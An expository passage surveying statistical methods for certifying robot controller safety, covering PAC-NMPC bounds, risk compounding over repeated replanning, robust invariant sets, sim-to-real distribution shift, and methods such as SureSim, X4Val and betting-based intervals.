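The two test systems were Cartpole, a cart that has to balance a pole, and a quadrotor that flies to a target. Neither had obstacles, and both used deterministic controllers. The verified region grew to 6.14 times its original volume for Cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. In both cases, the region became about 57% longer in each direction on average. The volume increases differ so much because Cartpole's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve.

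The comparison methods all used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows how often each controller broke a safety limit.

| Controller | Cartpole, original region | Cartpole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with stability-based rewards | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
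| SAC with safety constraints | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to a linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| Train-and-test loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The enlarged regions give the loop an advantage, because the loop grew them around its own controllers. But the other methods also failed the test in the original regions.

In the quadrotor result, the original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a controller could fail from every state in the original region and still meet the 1% limit on average failure over the enlarged region. The separate test on the original region rules this out.

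Curcio, Cao and Caccamo then tried the verified controllers on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at the robot. A version trained with noisy observations and actions brought the cart to rest in less than two seconds from every starting position, even with the fan on, while the linear controller usually took most of the 20-second run. On the quadrotor, the noise-trained controller had the smallest average tracking error, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on. These experiments measured settling times and tracking errors rather than counting failures over many runs, so they don't bound q for the real robots.

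The loop requires a lot of computation. On 1,000 processor cores, training took about 2.5 hours for Cartpole, 14 hours for the quadrotor, and 32 hours for the noise-trained version of the quadrotor controller. The comparison methods took about 4 and 10 hours on a single core.

### Do repeated tests inflate the error rate?

Every test in the loop uses new scenarios, so the certificate never uses training data. The loop still has a selection problem because it repeats the test until a controller passes. The correctness proof in *SMC-ES* covers only the final test and uses the same δ each time, and Curcio, Cao and Caccamo do not correct for earlier attempts.

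Suppose a candidate passes the test if it completes 459 rollouts without a failure, the minimum number for ε = δ = 1%. If every candidate has a failure probability just above 1%, each has about a 1% chance of passing.

| Attempts | Chance that a bad controller has passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |

A tester who keeps checking a bound until it looks good has the same problem, except that here the controller also changes between checks.

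The real inflation is probably much smaller, because only candidates with q just above the 1% limit add much to it. Early candidates may fail far more often than that, and even a controller with q = 2% has less than a 0.01% chance of passing 459 rollouts. Candidates with q below 1% can't cause a false acceptance.

The tests in *SMC-ES* were also longer than the minimum, at well over 1,000 consecutive successful runs according to the paper. A controller with q just above 1% has at most a 0.0043% chance of passing 1,000 rollouts, so the total error probability stays below 1% for up to 231 attempts. If the later experiments used tests of the same length, their 99% confidence holds up to that number of attempts. The count must include every attempt at every stage of enlarging the region, since any of them could have produced the final controller.

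A developer can also correct for repeated attempts without knowing in advance how many the loop will take, for example by giving attempt j an error rate of δ/(j(j + 1)). These error rates add up to at most δ however long the loop runs. With ε = δ = 1%, the first attempt needs 528 failure-free rollouts, the tenth needs 926 and the hundredth needs 1,376.

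## Can a guarantee be computed while the robot is running?

A test of 200 crossings certifies a controller before the robot is deployed. But many robots make a new plan several times a second, and each plan is in effect a new controller for the people and obstacles in view at that moment. There is no time to run 200 crossings with a plan that will be out of date in a fifth of a second, but a graphics processor can simulate thousands of short rollouts in that time. That is enough to bound the plan's expected cost and failure probability before the robot has finished carrying it out. The bound describes the simulated robot, so it holds for the real one only if the model of its dynamics and surroundings is accurate.

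### Reusing rollouts from earlier controllers

Running a full set of new rollouts after every small change to a controller is wasteful, because the rollouts of the previous version still say a lot about the new one. In 2015, Kobilarov, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization*, derived a bound that reuses them. Like a PAC-Bayes bound, it applies to the average over a probability distribution P of controllers. For the hall robot, P might be a bell curve over its preferred speed. The procedure repeats three steps:

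1. Draw n controllers from the current distribution and run one rollout with each.
2. Use the costs to choose a new distribution P.
3. Bound the expected cost of P from the rollouts of the last L distributions, P₁ to P_L.

The third step predicts how the new controllers will perform before any of them has run. It weights each old rollout by P(θ)/Pᵢ(θ), where θ is the controller that produced it. Importance sampling for rare events uses the same correction but applies it to the scenario instead of the controller. Suppose the hall robot's average speed rises from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. An old rollout at 1.1 m/s then counts 1.65 times, and one at 0.9 m/s counts 0.22 times. A rollout at 1.3 m/s counts 12 times, because the old distribution rarely produced that speed.

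These weights have no maximum, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Kobilarov instead uses a robust mean, a method from the statistician Olivier Catoni. It replaces each weighted cost X with

ln(1 + αX + α²X²/2) / α

where α is a small positive number. With α = 0.105, a value of 1 stays almost exactly 1, a value of 12.2 becomes 10.8, and a value of 1,000 becomes 82. A single rollout with an enormous weight therefore can't dominate the estimate. Let Ĵ be the average of these adjusted values. For a cost between 0 and J_ub, the bound is

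expected cost under P ≤ Ĵ + α J_ub² W / 2 + ln(1/δ) / (αLn)

The robust mean Ĵ estimates the cost of the new distribution. The middle term penalizes moving away from the old distributions, and the last term is the margin required for the confidence level, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

W measures the distance moved, as the average of exp(D₂(P‖Pᵢ)) over the old distributions. D₂ is the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence, and exp(D₂) is the average squared weight. For two bell curves of equal width, D₂ is the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. Shifts of one, two and three standard deviations give exp(D₂) values of 2.7, 55 and about 8,100, so the bound is useful only for small changes.

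The proof uses the score exp(αLn(true cost − Ĵ)), whose average is at most exp(α²Ln J_ub² W/2). By Markov's inequality, the score exceeds 1/δ times that average with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by αLn gives the formula.

The price of this flexibility is a loose bound. If no rollout fails, Ĵ is zero, and the best choice of α gives an upper bound on the failure probability of

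√(2W ln(1/δ) / (Ln))

With 200 rollouts and no change in the distribution (W = 1), this is 17% at 95% confidence. For a fixed controller with no failures in 200 rollouts, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is 1.5%.

Kobilarov tested the bound on a simulated point-shaped robot steering among round obstacles, with 200 rollouts per update and a window of ten updates. The initial controllers collided in about 30% of runs, and the bound on the collision probability eventually fell below 10%. In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor flew at 20 m/s through a cluttered environment with wind gusts. Its collision rate fell from more than 50% to about 15%, but Kobilarov considered the resulting bound still too high to be practical.

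### Minimising the bound at every replanning step

Model predictive control is the standard way to plan repeatedly. The robot plans a short distance ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, and plans again from where it ends up. Polevoy, Kobilarov and Moore (2023) build Kobilarov's bound into this loop in *Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control (PAC-NMPC)*.

In their car experiments, a plan covers 12 steps of 0.1 s and sets an acceleration and a steering rate for each step. The car is already carrying out the first two steps while the computer works on the rest, which leaves 20 numbers to choose. P is a bell curve over these numbers. The planning cycle goes like this:

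1. Draw 1,024 plans from P.
2. Simulate each one with random disturbances. A feedback rule steers the simulated car back towards its planned path, so the bound takes these corrections into account.
3. Record the cost of each rollout and whether it broke a constraint, for example by hitting an obstacle.
4. Adjust the centre and width of P to minimise the upper bound on expected cost plus ten times the upper bound on the probability of breaking a constraint.
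5. Repeat until the 0.2 s are up, then send the plan at the centre of P to the car.

Because the planner minimises the bound, it makes many small adjustments. If all 20 numbers shifted by half a standard deviation, D₂ would be 5 and the failure-free bound would grow twelvefold. Shifting each by a tenth of a standard deviation would increase the bound by only about 11%.

| Robot | Adjustments per 0.2 s | Time for each | Rollouts behind each bound | Reported bound on collision probability | Lowest bound the formula allows |
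|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 54 | 3.7 ms | 5,120 | 5% or less | 3.4% |
| Real car | 10 | 20 ms | 2,048 | 10% or less | 5.4% |
| Real fixed-wing aircraft | 22 | 8.5 ms | 1,024 | about 10% | 7.6% |

The last column gives what the bound would be with no collisions and no change in P. Much of each reported bound therefore comes from the formula rather than from collisions in the rollouts. The real robots have higher bounds partly because their computers could reuse fewer batches in the time available.

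The real car was a tenth-scale rally car that ran the planner on board. It followed a looping route past virtual obstacles while a motion-capture system tracked its position. Polevoy and colleagues had fitted the car's noise model to 2,500 measurements. With the noise model and feedback, the car avoided every obstacle. With the noise model but no feedback, it hit obstacles twice, probably because of dynamics missing from the model. When the planner ignored noise, the car collided both with and without feedback. The aircraft, which had a 24-inch wingspan and a 17-dimensional state, flew five loops of a square course around obstacles.

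Polevoy and colleagues checked the bounds against separate estimates of the collision probability from the noisy simulation model. In the simulated drive, the estimate exceeded the bound in only one of 482 planning intervals, although δ was 5%. When the planner ignored noise, the bound held in 93.9% of intervals with feedback and in 64.7% without it.

### Several robots planning at once

If several robots plan this way, each has to allow for the others' plans. In *Multi-Agent Feedback Motion Planning using Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Gonzales, Polevoy and colleagues, 2025), the robots exchange their states and their distributions P at the start of each interval. Each robot then simulates its own plan together with random draws from its teammates' distributions.

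In simulation, three small cars drove in a wedge formation through 50 obstacle fields. With accurate positions, the paper's planner had no collisions, while RA-MPPI, a rival planner that limits CVaR, had 38. With large random errors in the shared positions, a planner that ignored the errors had 26 collisions and broke its cost bound in about 10% of plans. A planner that included the errors in its rollouts had two collisions and broke its bound in about 2% of plans.

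The bound treats the teammates' controllers as fixed during the interval, but all the robots are revising their plans at the same time. Gonzales and colleagues found that this can also leave robots stuck. Three cars swapping places across a circle avoided one another but deadlocked in 20% of trials, until an extra cost term gave them a consistent rule for which way to turn. The approach relies on robots broadcasting their plans, so it wouldn't carry over directly to pedestrians.

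### Guidance from a learned controller

A planner that looks just over a second ahead can steer into a dead end. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo et al., 2026) addresses this with two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. One, the actor, is a complete learned controller. The other is combined with the actor to give a value function, which estimates the total cost of reaching the goal from a given situation.

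The planner starts from the actor's suggested path unless that path already breaks a constraint. It adds the value function's estimate at the end of each rollout to that rollout's cost, so that a plan leading into a trap gets a high cost. It also enforces two hard limits: the bound on the probability of breaking a constraint must be at most 10%, and an upper bound on the estimated remaining cost at the end of the plan must be no higher than the current estimate.

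Both networks need sensor readings as inputs, including future readings that the robot doesn't have yet. For an earlier system, a car with a laser scanner, Polevoy, Gonzales and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function*, calculated future scans geometrically from the current one. They noted that guarantees involving the value function assume these predictions are accurate. The 2026 system controls a fixed-wing aircraft with a forward-facing depth camera, and the geometric method left too many pixels blank in its images. So a third network predicts the future depth image, at a resolution of 16 × 12 pixels, from the current image and the planned movement.

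Monte Carlo dropout represents the networks' uncertainty by switching off a different random selection of their neurons in each rollout. In simulated car drives, the expected-cost bound held in every planning interval with dropout, but was too low in 65% of them without it. The reference estimates also used dropout, so this result shows that the bound covers the uncertainty in the model, but not that dropout measures the networks' actual error.

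The test rooms contained semicircles of pillars facing the starting point, because the aircraft can't reliably stop and turn round inside such a trap. The main baselines were the actor flying alone and an unguided PAC-NMPC planner that built a map and searched it for a route.

| Successful flights | Actor alone | PAC-NMPC with map and route search | PAC-NMPC guided by the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
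| 100 simulated rooms | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| The same rooms with a horizontal bar added | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| 10 real rooms | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Training included no horizontal obstacles, and the actor's success rate fell by 35 percentage points when one appeared. In the simulated rooms, the success rate of guidance fell to 3% without the actor's starting point and to 11% without the learned image prediction.

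The hardware results are encouraging but rest on only ten flights per method, of which the guided planner completed eight successfully and the actor four. If the two were equally good, the guided planner would lead by at least this much about 8% of the time. With two failures in ten flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 51%. The evidence on collisions from the real car is somewhat better. Polevoy and colleagues report that over 20 obstacle courses, the actor alone had three violations and the guided planner had none, though it got stuck once.

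### The bound covers a distribution, but the robot runs one plan

PAC-NMPC bounds the average failure probability over plans drawn from P, but then carries out the most likely plan, at the centre of P, which can fail far more often than the average. Suppose a thin pole stands straight ahead of the hall robot. The plans drawn from P spread out to the left and right, and only those within a tenth of a standard deviation of the centre hit the pole. About 8% of draws fall in that range, so an upper bound of 10% on the average is correct, even though the plan the robot carries out hits the pole every time.

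The 2026 version reduces this gap with a final adjustment that makes P very narrow, so nearly all of its plans resemble the one at the centre. Polevoy and colleagues found that the resulting bounds were often tighter too.

The stated 95% confidence is not strictly proved for the plan that PAC-NMPC selects. Kobilarov's proof treats P and α as fixed before the rollouts, and the paper's conclusion describes the results as bounds for fixed policies. PAC-NMPC searches for the P and α that minimize the bound on the same rollouts it then uses to compute the bound. It also rescales the weights to a fixed total, a step that the proof doesn't include. The single excess in 482 intervals suggests that the formula is loose enough to make up for this error in practice.

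Once the planner has settled on a plan, simulating that plan 1,024 more times would deal with both problems. If none of these rollouts fails, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is 0.29% at 95% confidence, compared with 5.4% at best from Kobilarov's formula for the real car. On that car, a whole adjustment with 1,024 rollouts takes about 20 ms, a tenth of the planning interval. The bound would need a correction if the computer discarded plans that failed this test and tried others.

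### Sampling what an obstacle may do next

A planner can also work with a single plan from the start. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *CC-VPSTO*, look for the cheapest trajectory that satisfies a chance constraint:

minimise the cost of trajectory x, subject to Pr[x breaks a constraint] ≤ ε

In the demonstration, a robot arm has to move a ball-shaped tip across a conveyor belt as quickly as possible. A box sits on the belt, which randomly speeds up, slows down or changes direction. The arm can pass in front of the box or behind it, and the better choice depends on where the box is likely to go.

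The planner samples possible futures for the box and counts how many would end in a collision with a candidate trajectory. Brudermüller and colleagues set the permitted share of collisions below ε, by a margin that depends on the sample size and the confidence level. A limit of ε itself would be too lenient, because the search tends to select trajectories that happen to suit those particular samples. To show how large such a margin can be, the binomial test for a fixed controller with ε = 10% and 100 sampled futures permits four collisions at 95% confidence instead of ten.

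The method counts each future once, however many time steps the collision lasts. Planners that calculate a collision probability for every step and then combine them can greatly overestimate the risk. If the box has a 1% chance of blocking the path and stays there for 50 steps, adding the probabilities gives 50% and treating the steps as independent gives 39%, but the true probability is 1%.

The proof that the selected trajectory meets the constraint assumes that the trajectory is independent of the sampled futures. This assumption is false when the planner has used those futures to choose the trajectory, and the paper discusses using the rule as a heuristic in such cases. Testing the final trajectory on fresh futures would restore the binomial guarantee here as well. The formulation also leaves out uncertainty that depends on the robot's state. It therefore suits a box on a belt, whose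 motion doesn't depend on the arm, but doesn't cover a person who hesitates when the arm approaches. For the same reason, a conformal tube built from old recordings may not fit a new controller.

### How risk adds up over a crossing

Each of these bounds covers a plan of about a second, given what the robot observes now. The bound doesn't account for a child behind a pillar unless the sensors detect the child or the model allows for hidden people. Polevoy and colleagues state that their bounds don't guarantee safety over continued operation.

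There are two ways to combine K intervals. If the failure probability of each interval is at most ε, whatever happened in the earlier ones, the robot gets through all of them with probability at least

(1 − ε)^K

The intervals don't have to be independent, but the limit must hold for every situation the robot can reach without failing. With the union bound, which requires only a limit on each interval's overall failure probability, the chance of at least one failure is at most Kε. The two bounds are nearly the same for small risks.

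With a new plan every 0.2 s, a 60 s crossing has 300 intervals.

| Limit on failure probability per interval | Guaranteed chance of a safe crossing, (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ | Union bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.0001% | above 100%, so no information |
| 1% | 4.9% | above 100%, so no information |
| 0.1% | 74% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 3% |

The 5% limit reported for the simulated car therefore guarantees practically nothing about a whole crossing. This is partly because the bounds count the same danger more than once. Each bound covers a 1.2 s plan, but the car carries out only 0.2 s of it, so a danger one second ahead raises the bound in several consecutive plans. Even if the car completed each plan before making the next, it would need 50 plans, and the guaranteed probability of a safe crossing would be only 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%.

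To limit the failure probability of the crossing to 5%, each of the 300 plans must have a failure probability of at most about 0.017%. Showing this at 95% confidence takes roughly 18,000 failure-free rollouts per plan. The error rates δ also add up, so with δ = 5% for each plan, as many as 15 of the 300 bounds could be expected to be wrong. Keeping the total error rate at 5% takes about 52,000 rollouts per plan. The simulated car's planner ran about 55,000 rollouts in each interval, so a fast computer could run this many, but it would have no time left to choose the plan. With Kobilarov's formula, it would take more than 600 million rollouts per plan, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts.

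These calculations also assume that the planner finds an acceptable plan every time. It may not, because a robot can satisfy the limit for the next 1.2 s and still be moving too fast to avoid a wall just beyond the end of the plan.

Testing whole crossings avoids the compounding. This is possible because the robot's replanning rule is one fixed controller, however many plans it produces. Four failures in 200 simulated crossings bound its failure probability over the full 60 s at 4.5%. The bounds computed during the run can instead be used to detect when the next second looks unusually dangerous, so that the robot can slow down or choose another route. In one of the real flights, for instance, the bound jumped when the depth camera produced spurious readings.

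### Reaching a state that is safe forever

As K grows, (1 − ε)^K falls towards zero, so no fixed risk per step can guarantee safety over unlimited time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this problem by looking for a robust invariant set, a group of states that the system can never leave, whatever disturbance occurs. No further risk accumulates once the system is inside, so it only has to stay safe until it gets there.

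They also prove that this is unavoidable under their assumptions. If the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state.

The method first computes an invariant set from the dynamics and the range of possible disturbances, without using samples. It then uses n sampled disturbances to find a function h that scores each state. The score must be zero or negative outside the safe region. For every sampled disturbance, it must also grow by at least a factor r > 1 at each step until the system reaches the invariant set.

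Since the score can't exceed some maximum H, it can't grow for long. A system that starts with a score of h₀ has to reach the invariant set within

K = ⌊ln(H/h₀) / ln r⌋ + 1 steps

where the brackets mean rounding down. The scenario approach supplies the number of samples. If h has m adjustable coefficients and

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

then, with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance breaks the growth rule with probability at most ε at each step. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, where K is now only the number of steps to the invariant set. The error rate δ applies once, however long the system runs, because the same set of samples covers all the states and steps.

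Suppose r is 1.1 and the robot starts with a quarter of the maximum score. Then K is 15, and with ε = 3% the guarantee is 0.97¹⁵, or 63%. For a robot that starts one step away, the guarantee is 97%. In a two-dimensional example, h is a polynomial of degree four with up to 15 coefficients, and the numerical method adds one more variable. With δ = 0.1%, the formula requires 1,528 sampled disturbances.

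The invariant set in this example fills 10% of the safe region, but the method certified states in about 87% of the region, with guarantees of varying strength. From one such state, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 94%. An earlier method, which compounds the risk at every step, can guarantee less than a 5% probability of staying safe for 100 steps.

For these results, Wu and colleagues assume that the dynamics are continuous and known exactly, and that the disturbances are independent from step to step and come from a fixed distribution. The disturbances must also stay within a known, bounded range, and every part of that range must have some chance of occurring. Bell-curve noise, which PAC-NMPC uses, has no maximum, so it doesn't qualify. The numerical method also needs polynomial dynamics. On nine benchmark systems with up to six dimensions, it took between 23 seconds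 and 16 minutes, so an engineer would have to compute the certificate before the robot sets off.

For the hall robot, an alcove that people can't enter could serve as an invariant set, provided the robot can stay parked there despite any disturbance. The open floor may contain no such set. If a pedestrian in the model can walk into a stationary robot anywhere in the hall, the robot's chance of avoiding a collision forever is zero under these assumptions, whatever controller it uses.

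## Does a guarantee from simulation hold for the real robot?

A bound computed from simulated rollouts describes the simulated robot. Suppose the real hall has a more slippery floor than the simulated one, so the robot takes longer to stop and fails in 5% of real crossings but only 2% of simulated ones. More simulation then narrows the bound around the wrong value:

| Simulated crossings | Simulated failures | Upper bound on failure probability, at 95% |
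|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2.6% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 2.2% |

All three bounds are correct for the simulator but too low for the real robot. The simulator's bias of three percentage points stays the same however many crossings the tester simulates. The margin in the bound allows only for chance, so it shrinks as the number of crossings grows. The bound from 20,000 crossings is therefore the furthest from the real robot's true value, although it looks the most precise.

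### Measuring the gap

Vincent and colleagues describe the simulator's error by comparing two cost distributions. Let F_sim(y) be the probability that a simulated rollout costs at most y, and F_real(y) the same probability for the real robot. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest value, over all cost levels y, of

F_sim(y) − F_real(y)

The tester assumes that this distance is at most κ. If 90% of simulated crossings take 30 s or less but only 87% of real ones do, the gap at 30 s is 0.03, and κ must be at least as large as the gap at every time. The distance is one-sided because only a shift towards higher costs can make an upper bound too low. For failure counts, the assumption is q_real ≤ q_sim + κ, so the slippery floor corresponds to κ = 0.03.

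The distance can be large even when the simulator is nearly right. About 150 of the 200 hall crossings took 20.9 s. If every real crossing took half a second longer, three quarters of them would move past 20.9 s and the distance would be about 0.75, although the mean would rise by only half a second. The large distance affects the bound on expected cost, which uses the whole distribution, but not the failure bound, which depends only on the difference in failure rates.

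### Bounds that tolerate a shift

Each of the earlier bounds needs one change to allow for κ. These are the results for the hall robot with κ = 0.03 and 95% confidence:

- For the failure probability, the tester adds κ to the Clopper–Pearson bound, because the real failure probability is at most κ above the simulated one. The bound rises from 4.5% to 7.5%.
- For the expected cost, the tester replaces the DKW gap η with η + κ. The sampled curve lies at most η above the simulator's true curve, which lies at most κ above the real one. The formula now moves the equivalent of 23.3 crossings from 15 s to 60 s instead of 17.3, and the bound rises from 25.9 s to about 27.2 s.
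- For the VaR, the tester uses the level τ + κ. If at least 93% of simulated crossings take no more than y seconds, at least 90% of real ones do. The bound moves from the 13th slowest crossing to the 8th slowest, which also took 36 s.
- For the CVaR, the tester again replaces η with η + κ. With 200 crossings the bound was already the uninformative 60 s. With 2,000 it rises from 47.4 s to 54.6 s.

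Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much confidence the ordinary bounds lose if the tester ignores the shift. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of simulated crossings and 5% of real ones. The ordinary bound on its failure rate falls below the real rate of 5% whenever the simulated test has four failures or fewer, which happens in 63% of tests. A bound with a stated confidence of 95% therefore holds for the real robot in only 37% of tests.

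The expected-cost bound loses less, because it had more room to spare. Its guaranteed confidence becomes

1 − exp(−2n(η − κ)²)

which is 72% for 200 crossings. With 2,000 crossings η is only 0.027, less than κ, and no guarantee remains. Vincent and colleagues warn against choosing a looser bound in the hope that it will absorb the simulator's error. The tester should use the tightest bound available and add κ explicitly.

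### Tests with altered start states

To check these formulas, Vincent and colleagues computed bounds in one simulator and compared them with the results in a second simulator, which differed only in the spread of the robot's random start states.

Of 1,000 ordinary VaR bounds computed for Half Cheetah, the two-legged runner, the share that held after the change always exceeded the minimum that the formula predicted. When the start states varied less than the simulator assumed, the bounds held more often than before, so the prediction was too pessimistic. The formula is cautious because it uses the largest gap anywhere between the two distributions, while a VaR depends on the gap near one cost level.

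The failure bounds for the four-legged Ant allowed for shifts of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. Each bound held with its stated confidence whenever the true shift was no larger than the shift it allowed for.

These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they do not address the hardest practical problem, which is measuring the shift from simulation to a real robot. Both "worlds" were simulators, so 10,000 runs in each were enough to measure the shift.

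### The shift is unknown

Nobody can run the real robot 10,000 times, and Vincent and colleagues concede that κ may be difficult to specify. κ has to cover every difference between simulation and reality, including differences in how real and simulated people react to the robot. If the true shift is 0.06, a bound computed with κ = 0.03 is not guaranteed to hold. If the tester chooses κ = 0.2 to be safe, the hall robot's failure bound becomes 24.5%.

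Using real trials to bound κ is circular. Suppose the tester knows from extensive simulation that q_sim is 2% and wants to show that κ is at most 0.03. The tester must then show that the real robot fails in at most 5% of crossings. A run of 181 real crossings with no more than four failures would be enough, but that result would certify the real robot without the simulator.

The same thing happens with crossing times. With 60 real crossings, η is 0.158, so the shift could be as large as 0.158 even if the real and simulated curves matched perfectly. Using that value for κ gives about the same bound on the mean as the 60 real crossings alone.

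A measured κ is more useful if it also applies to other controllers. A company could then measure the shift once with an old controller and test ten new ones in simulation. But a new controller may drive faster or brake harder than the old one, and so depend on parts of the simulator that the real trials did not test.

Another option is to measure the simulator's error one step at a time. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a margin for each state and action that, with a stated confidence, covers the difference between a model's next state and the random system's average next state. An engineer can allow for this margin when designing the controller. The paper notes that simulators can supply the samples in parallel. However, if the samples come from a second simulator, the margin covers only the difference between the first model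 and that simulator.

### Pairing real trials with simulated twins

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimates the simulator's bias from real trials instead of assuming κ, and uses a large number of simulations to reduce the remaining uncertainty. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

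1. Draw n + N scenarios from the conditions the robot will face.
2. Build a simulated twin of each scenario, with the same objects in the same places, and run the controller in all of them.
3. Choose n of the scenarios at random and run the real robot in those as well.
4. For each of these n pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's bias.
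5. Add this estimate to the average of all the simulated results.

Let Yᵢ be the real result in scenario i and Sᵢ the simulated one. The estimate is

[(Y₁ − S₁) + … + (Yₙ − Sₙ)] / n + (S₁ + … + Sₙ₊ₙ′) / (n + n′), with n′ = N

Suppose the real hall robot takes 24.0 s on average in 60 crossings, while their simulated twins average 22.5 s. The estimated bias is 1.5 s. If all 2,060 simulated crossings average 22.0 s, the corrected estimate is 22.0 + 1.5 = 23.5 s. This is lower than the real average of 24.0 s because the 60 scenarios were harder than usual in the simulator, and probably in reality too.

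The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, but its precision depends on how consistent the simulator's errors are. If real crossing times have a standard deviation of 7.3 s but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 4 s, the standard error falls from 0.94 s to about 0.54 s. Extra simulations can't reduce it below 0.52 s because they add no information about the simulator's bias.

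SureSim uses Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting method to turn the estimate into a confidence interval. The interval is valid for any sample size, as long as the results lie within known limits.

### What pairing saved

The experiments used a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other small objects. The researchers built 3D models of about 120 objects from single photographs and matched the simulated cameras, table and gripper to the real ones. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial scores in between. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different object positions to make the prediction more reliable.

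One controller was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements. It had been trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose controller trained further on seven objects. Every test used 60 pairs and 90% confidence.

| Controller and test | Mean real score | Mean score of the twins | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
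|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0 with four starting positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500 extra simulations.

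The last row of the table shows a case where simulation doesn't help. The real robot nearly always succeeded, and its rare failures had almost no relation to the simulated ones (correlation −0.05). Subtracting the simulated score therefore added noise, and the differences varied twice as much as the real scores alone.

This is a serious limitation for safety tests, because good robots rarely fail. Suppose the hall robot fails in 2% of crossings both in reality and in simulation. Pairing reduces the variance only if more than half of the real failures also occur in the simulated twins of those crossings. If the simulated failures occur in different crossings, pairing increases the variance, even though the simulated failure rate is correct.

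The guarantee also requires the real and simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution. There were only 120 real objects, so the extra simulated objects came from a public library, with those unlike the real set removed. With four starting positions, π0 scored 0.820 on the simulated twins of the real objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected score is about 0.78, and the real average is 0.825. Part of this difference may come from the choice of objects, and pairing can't correct for that.

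### Using simulation without twins

Many tests have no natural twin. For example, a company may have real data from an old controller and simulations of a new one in other buildings. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the twin with a neural network that predicts the real result from a description of the scenario. The network can learn from data from simulations, earlier controllers and other robots, even if that data is unrepresentative.

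The estimate has the same form as SureSim's. It averages the network's predictions over many scenarios from the intended setting and adds the average prediction error in real trials not used to train the network. In driving and robot-arm tests, X4Val reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so at best the same precision would take about 38% fewer real trials. The tester still needs real results from the new controller in the intended setting, and has to hold some back from training.

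Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that X4Val's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. They use simulators in a different way, to choose the stakes in a betting bound:

1. Each simulator in a collection predicts the mean and variance of the real results.
2. Before each real trial, the method averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that predicted the earlier trials well.
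3. It uses the average to decide how much to bet against each candidate value of the true mean.
4. The real result settles the bets, as in any other betting bound.

The gambler wins or loses money only on results from the real robot, so the interval remains valid even if a bad simulator leads to poor bets and makes it wider. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) had used a similar idea to improve a single estimate, but gave no interval.

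Chen and Weng's tests included a humanoid robot following joystick commands and a four-legged robot recovering after being hit by a swinging pendulum. Their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, though only 10% narrower with ten or fewer trials. For the pendulum test, they had no simulation of the robot and used a collection of artificial probability distributions instead. The improvement in that test came from better betting, so it isn't evidence that realistic simulation helps.

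### Learned world models as simulators

Building a physics simulation of every object takes a lot of work. A world model can replace it. This is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The controller responds to the predicted images as if they were real, and a person or another model judges whether the task succeeded.

Several world models rank controllers well. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates for three controllers on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six controllers, each with 90 matched real sessions. In that test the model received each controller's sequence of actions in advance, so the controller couldn't react to errors in the predicted images.

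A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't bound the real success rate, however. A world model that overestimates every controller's success rate by 15 percentage points still correlates perfectly with reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines correlation across controllers as the main measure of a good evaluator, which makes sense for choosing between controllers but not for certifying one.

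The errors are also often unsafe because they overstate the controller's success. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline model showed completed tasks after the gripper had missed the object. The baseline's success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both tested models made the tasks look easier than they were on the real robot, although the comparison used only five real runs per task and controller.

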